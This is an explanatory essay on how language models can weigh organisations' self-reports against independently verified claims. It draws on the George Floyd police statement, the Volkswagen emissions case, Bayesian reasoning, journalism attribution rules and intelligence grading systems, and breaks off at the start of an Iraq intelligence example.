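# Teaching language models to distinguish official self-reports from independently verified claims

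## What separates an official statement from an established fact?

An official statement is a claim that a government, company or other organisation publishes in its own name, usually in a press release, a bulletin, an annual report or a filing with a regulator. Many are *self-reports*, in which an organisation describes its own conduct, results or products. For example, a police force describes an arrest, a carmaker reports its cars' emissions, or a ministry announces that it has met its housing target. Outsiders may or may not check a self-report later. An established fact is a claim with enough support from sources other than the claimant that a careful writer would state it without mentioning who made it. There is no exact point at which a claim becomes an established fact.

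The difference matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because they answer in their own voice from text that other people wrote. When a user asks about the housing target, an assistant can answer that the ministry met it, or that the ministry says it did. The second answer uses *attribution*, which means saying who makes a claim. Attributing every claim would be tiresome and misleading, since official bodies are often the best source and sometimes the only one. The skill to teach is *source discernment*, which means changing one's belief more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. A model can easily learn *blanket scepticism* instead, which lowers its trust in sound and unsound claims alike.

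### The Minneapolis police and Volkswagen

On 25 May 2020, police officers in Minneapolis arrested George Floyd, a 46-year-old Black man, after a shop employee reported that he had paid with a suspected counterfeit $20 bill. He died that night. The next morning, according to the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis police cite 'fluid' situation for troubling misinformation* (2020), the police spokesman John Elder emailed reporters a short statement titled "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". The full text is in Axios' *How Minneapolis police initially described George Floyd's murder* (2021). Elder wrote that Floyd "physically resisted officers", that officers handcuffed him and "noted he appeared to be suffering medical distress", and that they called an ambulance. He added that nobody had used weapons, but did not mention any force by the police.

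A 17-year-old bystander filmed the arrest and posted the video on Facebook. It shows officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on Floyd's neck for 9 minutes and 29 seconds. More evidence later came from separate sources. The Hennepin County Medical Examiner (2020), whose office is separate from the police and prosecutors under Minnesota law, gave the cause of death as "cardiopulmonary arrest complicating law enforcement subdual, restraint, and neck compression" and classified the death as a homicide. In April 2021, after nearly three weeks of testimony, a jury convicted Chauvin of murder. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Minneapolis Police Officer Derek Chauvin Pleads Guilty in Federal Court*, he later admitted in a federal plea agreement that he had kept using force although he knew Floyd had lost consciousness and had no pulse.

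Much of the police statement was accurate, according to McCarthy (2021), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact who checked it line by line. Officers had come to investigate a reported forgery, and the shop employee had told them that Floyd seemed to be under the influence. Floyd resisted at first when officers tried to put him into a police car. The body cameras were mostly on. The sentence about weapons was misleading, since one officer had pointed a gun at Floyd, and the sentence about medical distress didn't mention that an officer had knelt on Floyd's neck. A reader who checked each sentence separately would have found most of them accurate, because the statement's worst fault was an omission.

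Elder denied any intent to deceive. Axios reported that he told the Los Angeles Times he had relied on sergeants who worked in the area and on a log of messages between officers and dispatchers. The log had no details about the use of force. He had not watched the body-camera footage, which he said would have meant waiting several hours. If that account is right, Elder was sincere but badly informed, and the problem was the statement's *provenance*, the record of where information came from and who passed it on. Everything in the statement came from inside the department, some of it second-hand. The department also had a *stake*, which is what a source gains if people believe its claim. But Kelly McBride, a journalism ethicist whom McCarthy interviewed, thought that police press releases are notoriously inaccurate even when the police have no stake in the story.

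Volkswagen's emissions figures were deliberately deceptive. American law requires carmakers to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their cars will meet federal emission limits, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen certified its diesel cars from model year 2009 onward and advertised them as "clean diesel". It also had evidence to offer, since the cars did pass the standard laboratory test, in which a car runs through a fixed driving cycle on rollers.

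Engineers at West Virginia University ran the first outside check that produced a different result. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, hired them to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases. Another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads. Yet the two dirtiest cars stayed under the limit when tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that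 both were Volkswagens. The engineers drew no conclusions beyond the three cars.

The regulators waited more than a year for an explanation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen employees answered increasingly specific questions with test results and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. In September 2015 the company admitted that its engineers had written software that detected the published test cycle and ran the full emission controls only during a test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* dates the formal notice of violation to 18 September 2015. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States. The company later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, according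 to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*.

### Kinds of official statement

Some official statements make themselves true. When a parliament enacts a law or a state railway sets a fare, the announcement helps create the fact, and a reader only has to confirm that the text is genuine. If the government sets a fare at €3, a report can state the fare without adding "the government says." This applies only to facts that the institution has the power to decide. The EPA's notice in September 2015 made it true that the EPA had accused Volkswagen of breaking the law, but not that Volkswagen had broken it. Similarly, a parliament's vote for a law against burglary creates the law but doesn't by itself reduce the number of burglaries.

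An assistant can normally state routine statistics plainly, such as monthly counts of births or of people out of work, and name the office so that the reader can look the number up. These statistics can be wrong, but an office typically compiles them on a fixed schedule by a published method, and the compilers seldom gain much from any single month's figure. The assistant needs to be more careful when somebody's job or budget depends on the figure. The subject of a statistic matters too. Volkswagen's certification results looked like routine data, with a standard test, standard units and a government certificate, but they were a company's claims about its own product.

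Claims about the speaker's own conduct are the hard cases because the speaker has both inside knowledge and a stake in being believed. The Minneapolis police were at the scene when most reporters were not, and the people who built Volkswagen's engine knew it better than anyone outside the company. A reader who rejects such claims loses information from the best-informed party, but accepting them lets that party judge itself. Attribution such as "the company says" is useful mostly for claims like these.

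An *admission against interest* is a statement that hurts the speaker, such as a company's report that it missed its target or a defendant's confession. Volkswagen's admission of September 2015 and Chauvin's plea are both examples. People rarely invent such admissions, so admissions tend to deserve more belief than boasts. But a defendant who pleads guilty usually gets something in return; Chauvin's agreement capped his sentence at 25 years. People also sometimes make a small admission to avoid a larger one. For months, Volkswagen's employees pointed regulators to technical problems, which was mildly embarrassing but kept the software hidden.

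One document can mix several of these kinds of statement. In its announcement of the Volkswagen agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice described offences to which the company had agreed to plead guilty, charges against six individuals, and civil claims. The department noted that the charges were "merely accusations" and the civil claims were "allegations only", except where those claims rested on the company's admissions. An assistant that summarised all of this as "what Volkswagen did" would lose these distinctions.

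### Degrees of independent verification

*Independent verification* is a check by someone who reaches a result without the claimant's data, money or permission. Few checks are independent in all three respects, so it is better to ask how independent a check is and what kinds of error it could catch.

Suppose a steel company reports that its emissions fell by 40%. An accountant who checks the company's meter readings can find an addition error or an omitted plant, but not a meter that reads low. If the company also chooses and pays the accountant, the accountant depends on it for money as well as data. An inspector who brings her own instruments to the plant collects her own data, but she needs permission to enter, and the managers know which day she is coming. A university team that measures the gas downwind of the chimneys needs nothing from the company.

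A check is also not independent if the claimant can recognise it and behave differently while it lasts. In the Volkswagen case, the two cars ran on rollers in the regulator's own laboratory in California. The test was independent by the usual standards, but the cars passed because Volkswagen's software could tell that a test was under way. The road measurements worked because the software did not treat an ordinary drive as a test. The bystander's video in Minneapolis was independent in the same practical way, because the police had no part in making it and no control over its release.

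Judging a self-report involves assessing both the source and the claim. *Source reliability* is how often the source has been right on similar matters. *Claim credibility* is how well the claim is supported, regardless of who makes it. A careful statistical office can publish a figure that doesn't fit any other evidence, and a habitual liar can give the correct time. Intelligence analysts therefore grade the two separately.

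### How official statements reach a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers make one in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the program predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to predict better. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. Developers use example answers, and ratings of answers by people or other models, to make some kinds of reply more likely than others.

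Predicting text doesn't require a model to track where a claim came from. If a press release says "emissions fell by 40%" and ten newspapers copy the sentence, it appears eleven times in the training data, and each copy pushes the same model parameters in the same direction. The model may learn who made the claim if the attribution appears nearby and helps with prediction, or it may learn only the 40% figure.

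Many assistants also use *retrieval*, in which a search program finds documents, often on the web, that match the user's question and gives the model their text to use in its answer. Provenance is easier to keep with retrieval, since the program can include the publisher's name and web address with the text. It also brings *knowledge conflicts*, in which two documents, or a document and the model's memory, contradict each other. For example, the model may have learned the company's 40% figure in pretraining and then retrieve an audit that found 12%.

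### The steel company's 40%

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each kind of evidence should change a reader's belief. The numbers below are invented. Suppose, for simplicity, that emissions either fell by 40% or did not fall, and that a reader initially gives each possibility a 50% probability.

The company now reports the fall. What matters is how probable that report was in either case. Suppose the company would report a fall with probability 0.95 if there had been one, and with probability 0.60 if there had not, because investors and customers like the news and few people will check. Dividing the first number by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. In terms of odds, the rule is:

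odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.58 to 1, a probability of 1.58 / 2.58, or 61%. The report is therefore weak evidence. An assistant that stated "emissions fell by 40%" as fact would be wrong almost four times in ten.

Most disagreements about whether to trust the company are about the 0.60, the probability that it would make the announcement if the claim were false. If false reports bring heavy fines and inspectors call often, the figure might be 0.05, and the same announcement would raise the reader's belief from 50% to 95%. If the company would be equally likely to make the announcement whether or not the claim were true, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 50%. It is a mistake to treat such an announcement as evidence that the claim is false, as blanket sceptics do. The result also depends on the reader's initial belief. With the 0.60 figure,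 a reader who began at 90% after seeing the company close its coal-fired furnaces would end at 93%, and one who began at 5% would end at about 8%.

Economists use *cheap talk* models to study how a speaker's stake limits what a listener can learn. In these models, sending a message doesn't itself affect the speaker's payoff, and nobody can check whether the message is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will report only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that communication is more informative when their preferences are closer. Suppose a company's true cut is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40%, and the company always wants readers to believe a figure five points too high. Exact figures are then useless, because the company would inflate them, readers would learn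 to discount them, and the company would inflate them further. The company can still communicate with two vague messages, "small" for cuts under 10% and "large" for cuts over 10%. Readers who hear "small" guess 5%, and readers who hear "large" guess 25%. A company with a true cut of exactly 10% would like readers to believe 15%, which is halfway between the two guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Companies below that point prefer "small" and companies above it prefer "large". If the company wants to exaggerate by ten points or more, no such dividing point exists and readers learn nothing.

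The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain that a speaker can reveal everything when their interests are identical to the listener's, but that their statements are uninformative when those interests are directly opposed. Real self-reports seldom fit this model exactly, because lying can have consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme and, at the other, disclosure in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A company that files audited accounts under threat of prosecution falls somewhere between the two.

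### Ten newspapers and one audit

Ten newspapers now print the company's announcement. If each of them prints whatever the company sends out, their reports should not change the reader's confidence in the claim. A reader who mistakes them for ten independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.58, will multiply the ten ratios, get odds of about 99 to 1, and become 99% confident, even though nobody has measured anything since the announcement.

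The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the general argument in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), a paper on how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. For two sources, the company and one newspaper, the combined likelihood ratio is a product of two fractions:

(P(company reports fall | fall) / P(company reports fall | no fall)) × (P(paper repeats it | report, fall) / P(paper repeats it | report, no fall))

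The first fraction is 1.58, as before. If the newspaper prints 80% of the company's announcements whether they are true or false, the second is 0.80 / 0.80, or 1, so the newspaper's report adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". A newspaper that printed only 40% of the announcements would also add none, provided that truth had no influence on which ones it chose. A second source adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. It might have observed the matter for itself or critically examined the first source's claim.

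In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) objects that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady also offers a qualified defence of treating the number of people who agree as evidence. In the steel example, the cancellation follows arithmetically once the two probabilities are equal, but real newspapers may be better at telling true announcements from false ones. If each paper did a little checking, and printed a true announcement with probability 0.90 and a false one with probability 0.80, ten such papers would together raise belief from 61% to about 84%, provided their checks were independent. This is a real gain, though well short of 99%, and a reader can claim it only with some reason to think that the papers checked.

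An independent audit is much stronger evidence. Suppose the auditors would confirm a true fall with probability 0.90 and wrongly confirm a false one with probability 0.05. Their confirmation would then have a likelihood ratio of 18, raising the odds from 1.58:1 to 28.5:1 and belief from 61% to about 97%. The company's own statement adds little to this, because a reader who had seen only the audit would be at 95%. If the auditors fail to confirm the fall, belief drops to about 14%.

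This result depends on the 0.05, which in turn depends on how independent the audit is. Auditors who work only from the company's own meter readings might confirm a fall that never happened half the time. Their ratio would be 1.8, and belief would rise only to 74%. Volkswagen's software made the laboratory test even less informative by letting dirty cars pass as well as clean ones. The ratio was therefore close to 1, while people outside the company assumed it was high.

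Several independent checks can be stronger together than any one of them would suggest. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), model a reader who must judge together whether sources are independent, how reliable they are and how plausible their reports are. One chapter, *Testimony* (2003), deals with "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an unlikely report from several independent witnesses can inspire more confidence than a likelier one. If three people who have never met all describe a green flame over the steelworks, chance is a poor explanation, because people making things up would be unlikely to invent the same odd detail.

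That reasoning is safest when unreliable sources err at random. Bovens and Hartmann's model had challenged the traditional view that varied evidence supports a claim better than more evidence of one kind. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticised the model for treating unreliable sources as if they answered at random, and showed that the traditional view recovers from the challenge if those sources are systematically biased instead. Errors in self-reports seem better described as biased than random. If ten steel companies can each qualify for the same subsidy by reporting a 40% fall, all ten may well report one without having spoken to each other.

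### Admissions and silence

Instead of boasting, the company could have admitted that emissions did not fall, or published nothing. In the next table, the probabilities of these three options add up to 1, both if emissions fell and if they did not. The table applies each piece of evidence separately to a reader who starts at 50%.

| What the reader learns | Probability if emissions fell | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio for a fall | Belief in the fall |
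|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company reports a fall | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 61% |
| The company publishes nothing | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 12% |
| The company admits there was no fall | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9% |
| An independent audit confirms a fall | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |

The boast shifts the reader's estimate by 11 points, and the admission shifts it by 41. A company with bad news admits it only one time in ten here, but a company with good news almost never denies it, so the admission is ten times as probable if there was no fall as if there was one. The company is equally honest in every row, but it would make the boast falsely more often than the admission.

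Unwelcome results can be rare in research that drug companies sponsor. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove distortion, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Still, a reader who knows only who sponsored a study has good reason to pay special attention when a company's own study finds against its drug.

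The silent company fares nearly as badly in the table as the one that confesses, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) offers a theoretical reason. When sellers can withhold information about a product but cannot falsify it, buyers expect whatever is withheld to be unfavourable. If five steel companies have certified emissions cuts of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0%, the one with 40% publishes its certificate. Readers then know that no silent company achieved 40%, and guess that the silent ones average 15%. The company with 30% does better to publish than to let people think 15%, so it publishes too. That lowers the average of the rest to 10%, so the company with 20% publishes, followed by the one with 10%, until only the company that cut nothing has no reason to publish.

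The argument holds only if readers know that a certificate exists. If the steel company is a small firm that rarely publishes environmental figures, it might stay silent with probability 0.90 after a fall and 0.95 without one, and its silence would lower a reader's probability of a fall only from 50% to 49%. Sometimes a company is silent because nobody measured. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews this literature and considers, among other questions, whether sellers will test too little when testing is costly.

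Readers do not infer as firmly as the theory predicts that withheld information is unfavourable. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld, unless they received repeated feedback on whether their guesses were right.

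## How do journalists and intelligence analysts handle official claims?

Reporters and intelligence analysts work with self-reports every day, and both professions have written rules for handling them. Reporters write for people who can't see their notes, so newsroom rules mostly cover what to tell readers about a source. Analysts combine each report with many others, so their rules focus more on grading reports. An assistant does some of both jobs, since it combines documents the user hasn't read and then answers in a few sentences.

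### When a claim needs a named source

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, tells its reporters in its *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) to attribute anything that "could reasonably be disputed". They should also give the source's full name and enough detail to explain why the person is credible, and say when a quotation comes from a press release. The agency's older guidance, *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, requires attribution only for disputable facts that AP staff did not witness, gather or confirm. A reporter who watched an arrest can describe it without attribution, but one who has only the police department's email has to attribute the account to the police. The attribution goes in the same sentence as the information. The reporter repeats it when later paragraphs give more details from the same source, unless the context makes the attribution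 clear.

Reuters' *Standards & Values* says the best source on an event is generally a Reuters journalist or camera that witnessed it. The agency then prefers named sources, because they take responsibility for what they say. For unnamed sources, it asks reporters to weigh "track record, position and motive", which this report calls source reliability, access to the facts, and stake. Reuters also does not let staff label a supplied photograph just "handout". They have to write something like "U.S. Army Photo", so that readers can judge the picture for themselves.

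Under the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, journalists should normally attribute claims, allegations and material facts that they cannot corroborate. AP's rule depends instead on whether somebody might dispute the claim. The two rules usually lead to the same decision, but the BBC's seems easier to apply to a claim that nobody has questioned yet. On the morning after George Floyd's death, a reporter might not have guessed that anyone would dispute the words "medical incident", but would have known that the police were their only source.

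Reporters may state a fact without attribution if it is beyond reasonable dispute or they have established it themselves. The Associated Press tells reporters not to attribute obvious or well-known information to anonymous sources and to "just state the information as fact". Newsrooms disagree about how far to take this. *Attribution and Sourcing* (2003), from the journalism training institute Poynter, sets out a range of views. At the strict end, reporters must attribute everything except what they saw themselves and what is established knowledge. At the relaxed end, too much attribution is seen as clutter, and reporters are expected to verify claims themselves. The relaxed approach demands a lot of reporters, because if they don't verify claims, they are in effect printing press releases.

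Attributing a claim doesn't verify it, though. Suppose a newspaper had written that a man died after a medical incident, according to an emailed statement from the police spokesman John Elder. That sentence names a person, gives his position and identifies the document, so it fully meets AP's attribution rule, but it would still have misled almost everyone who read it. Other rules might have helped more. Reuters asks reporters to cross-check, talk to all sides and try to disprove their own stories. For data, AP asks about the method, the sample size, the date of collection and whether other data could confirm or challenge the figures.

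AP also requires its reporters to try to get information on the record, or at least confirm it themselves, before they pick up another outlet's anonymously sourced story. If they use the other outlet's material anyway, they must credit that outlet and include its description of the source. If every newspaper treated press releases the same way, readers would be less likely to mistake ten copies of one announcement for ten separate sources.

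### "Said" and "claimed"

Most newsrooms prefer "said" to livelier verbs. Oxford University Press' *Verbs to Avoid for Attribution*, from a journalism textbook, explains that "claimed" casts doubt on a remark. "Admitted" implies that the speaker conceded a point or confessed to an error. Reporters also avoid "believes" and "hopes", as in "The ministry believes it met its target", because they know only what the source told them, not what the source thinks.

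A writer who uses "said" for one government and "claimed" for another implies that the first is more credible without giving a reason. If there is a reason for doubt, the writer can put it in the sentence: "The company said its emissions fell by 40%, but an audit found 12%." It's easy to teach a model to write "claims" after the name of every ministry, which would look careful but would cast doubt on every official statement, whether or not there was a reason to.

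### What an organisation may say about itself

Like an assistant with a search tool, Wikipedia's volunteer editors depend on what others have published, because they aren't supposed to interview anyone or do original research. Under Wikipedia's policies, they should base articles mainly on reliable sources that are independent of the subject.

The verifiability policy makes an exception for self-published material, such as a company's website, when it is used as a source about the company. The material must not be unduly self-serving, make an exceptional claim, or make claims about other people or about events that don't directly involve the source. There must also be no reasonable doubt that it is authentic, and the article must not rest mainly on such material. By this standard, the steel company's website is good enough for the address of its head office and the name of its chief executive.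 An editor could fairly object to using it for the 40% cut in emissions, because that claim flatters the company.

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should not present seriously contested assertions as facts, or facts as opinions. When reliable sources make an uncontested factual statement, the article should normally state it directly. For example, "According to the national statistics office, the country has 16 regions" makes readers wonder whether the number is disputed. Of the rules in this section, this one comes closest to treating needless attribution as an error in itself, so it is a useful model for an assistant that is meant to attribute claims selectively.

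The weak point is the word "independent", since editors have to notice for themselves when a newspaper has only reprinted a press release.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers usually judge a website by opening new browser tabs and looking for what other people say about the organisation behind it, rather than by studying the site itself. Researchers at Stanford University named this habit *lateral reading*. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess live websites while thinking aloud.

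In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles from two groups of American children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with tens of thousands of members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away in 2002 after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. Both have serious-sounding names and professional-looking websites. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, while many historians thought both were reliable and most students preferred the College. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and look at the layout, references and web address, all of which the organisation itself had chosen. The fact-checkers read less of each site and reached better conclusions in less time.

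Readers can easily miss a source's stake in a claim, even when a web search would reveal it. In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) gave 3,446 American high-school students a set of tasks with a live internet connection. When asked to assess a climate change website whose publisher had ties to the fossil fuel industry, 96% of the students did not consider why those ties might make it less credible. In a later field study of 499 high-school students, Wineburg and colleagues (2022) found that those who had six lessons in lateral reading improved more than those who had ordinary classes.

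Lateral reading works only if somebody independent has written about the source. Somebody nearly always has if the source is a large company in a country with a free press, but if it is a ministry in a country where the government controls the newspapers, a search may return a hundred pages that all repeat the ministry's statements. Lateral reading is also more useful for judging a source than for judging a particular claim, and intelligence services have long tried to keep these two judgements separate.

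### The Admiralty code

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a grading system during the Second World War, and NATO and many police and military organisations still use versions of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The labels below are from *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975). The descriptions summarise a later US Army manual that Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces.

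| Letter | Source reliability | What the Army manual adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubts; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; mostly valid information so far |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubts; some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts; some valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | A history of invalid information |
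| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Too little is known about the source |

| Number | Claim credibility |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| 2 | Probably true |
| 3 | Possibly true |
| 4 | Doubtfully true |
| 5 | Improbable |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter is based mainly on the source's past record, and the number on how well the report fits other information. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades. A model that treated F as worse than E would distrust every unfamiliar source.

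Grading the source and the report separately keeps analysts from counting the same evidence twice. If an officer gives a report a 2 only because the source is a B, a colleague who sees "B2" will think there are two reasons to believe the report when there is only one. Separate grades also make corrections easier. If a source turns out to be a liar, analysts can change the letter on all of that source's reports and keep believing the ones that other evidence supports.

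Suppose outsiders have checked a few of the steel company's earlier environmental figures and found most of them about right. That makes the company a B or a C, and a cautious officer would choose C. Nobody else has measured this year's emissions, and nothing contradicts the 40% figure, so the claim is a 3 and the announcement is rated C3. It stays C3 even if ten newspapers print it. If auditors with their own instruments confirm the fall, the rating becomes C1, and if they find no fall, it becomes C5. The letter stays at C for now in either case, although a few more failed checks should lower it. A company with no record at all would start at F3.

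The exercise also shows that the code has no grade for a source's stake in the claim. If the company had admitted that emissions did not fall, the letter would still be C, and the officer would have to remember to give the admission a better number, such as a 2, because companies seldom invent bad news about themselves. A single letter also hides differences between subjects, since a firm may report its steel output correctly every year and its emissions badly. The descriptions are loose, too. In the Army manual, C and D differ only in whether the doubts are "significant".

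### Separating evidence from judgement

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has two directives on how analysts should write: Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*.

Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. An assumption is something that the analyst supposes in order to make or support an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion. When an argument hangs on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. An analyst writing about the steel company might produce something like this:

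> The company reported that its emissions fell by 40%. It runs the meters itself and benefits if investors believe the figure. We found no outside measurement. We assume the meters are accurate. We judge that emissions probably fell, but if the meters read low, this judgement has little support.

ODNI gives analysts a fixed set of terms for probability, in which "likely" or "probable" means 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. In the invented steel company example, belief in the claimed fall was 61% after the announcement alone, which is "likely". It rose to about 97%, or "almost certain", if an independent audit confirmed the fall, and dropped to 14%, or "very unlikely", if the auditors failed to confirm it.

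Under the directive, analysts also should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst who wrote only that "the company says emissions fell" would have attributed the claim correctly but left out the judgement the reader wanted.

Directive 206 requires analysts to give a numbered reference whenever they cite a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The reference should be to the most original source that has the information in usable form, which for the steel story is the company's announcement and not one of the ten newspapers. When the source's quality matters to a judgement, analysts add a short description. It can cover the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and whether somebody may be trying to deceive. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the whole set of sources, including which ones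 matter most and which "are meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". The word "meaningfully" gives analysts a reason to ask whether two agreeing reports have the same origin.

Intelligence analysts increasingly use public material, including official statements. According to GovCIO Media's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, a newer ODNI standard sets stricter guidelines for citing publicly and commercially available information.

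Directive 206 requires agencies to remove sourcing information from an assessment before releasing it to the public, in order to protect spies and intercepts. The public version therefore reads like an official statement, giving conclusions without their sources, and it is the version likely to appear in a language model's training data.

### Why officials dominate the news

Reporters can follow newsroom rules and still fail to inform readers. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman, who observed reporters at work, argued in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972) that attribution partly serves to protect the reporter. In one of her examples, a senator says that the United States is behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile. The reporter can't check the claim before the deadline but can accurately report that the senator made it, perhaps with a quotation from someone who disagrees. This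 protects the newspaper from accusations of error or bias, but readers still don't know whether the claim is true.

Officials also get quoted more because they are easy to find. In *Making News* (1978), Tuchman described how news organisations station reporters at places that regularly produce usable stories, such as police headquarters, courts and legislatures. People outside those institutions have to do something unusual to get noticed.

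In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed what is now known as the *indexing hypothesis*, that journalists match the range of views in the news to the range of views in mainstream government debate. Critics get space when officials disagree with each other but tend to disappear when officials agree, however good their case. Bennett tested this on the New York Times' coverage of American funding for the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua in the 1980s, and found that opposition in the newspaper rose and fell with opposition in Congress.

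That was one newspaper's coverage of one dispute, and the pattern has exceptions. In *The Politics of Force* (2000), Regina Lawrence found that news about police violence normally follows the official account, but that a dramatic event can break the pattern. The 1991 video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King did so, as did the video from Minneapolis 29 years later. Still, if indexing is even roughly right, the number of news stories that carry a claim is a poor guide to how well anyone has checked it. This is a problem for a system that learns from news text, because repetition may make a claim more convincing to it.

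### What officers do with two grades

Officers are supposed to judge the letter and the number independently. An early sign that they don't came from a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. As Samet reports, fewer than half of the messages carried both grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching pair: A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6. B2 alone made up 74%.

Some matching is to be expected, because reliable sources tend to report true things, but it's hard to believe that three-quarters of all graded messages really deserved a B2 (usually reliable source, probably true information). Irwin and Mandel, in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), suggest that B2 is popular because it marks a report as valuable without making the officer look overconfident or uncritical. They also criticise the vague criteria behind the grades.

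A follow-up by Baker and Mace suggests that the number, which grades the information, is the harder grade to assign. Officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer about 15% of the time for the source and 49% of the time for the information. Giving them a flow diagram of simple questions made no difference. Someone who finds one grade much harder to assign may base it on the other. Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) found signs that officers did this, using the source's reliability as a cue to the information's credibility but not the reverse.

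Samet tested how 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the grades. Of these, 21 had used the system before. For each of 100 pairs of reports with different grades, the captains picked the report they thought more likely to be true. They also estimated the probability of each number given a letter and of each letter given a number, and assigned probabilities to the grades themselves. They repeated these tasks two weeks later.

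About a quarter of the captains treated the two grades as independent, and the rest treated them as closely linked. Each captain was fairly consistent about what the grades meant as probabilities, but the captains differed widely, so one officer's "probably true" could be a good deal stronger than another's. When they judged whether a report was true, the number influenced them much more than the letter did. The number is about the claim itself, but if the officer who wrote it took it from the letter, a reader who relies on it is unknowingly relying on the source's reputation. In small experiments by Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023), by contrast, analysts gave the two grades about equal weight.

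Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single number, the probability that the report is true, based on all the evidence including the source's actual record. This would remove the vague labels, but it would also omit the reasons for the number, so anyone who later learned something new about the source would have trouble working out how much to adjust the probability. An assistant can give an overall judgement along with the separate assessments behind it.

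### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies gave the country's leaders a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. It said that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. Most of the evidence for this claim came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his accounts to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them. The American analysts who relied on these reports could not question him.

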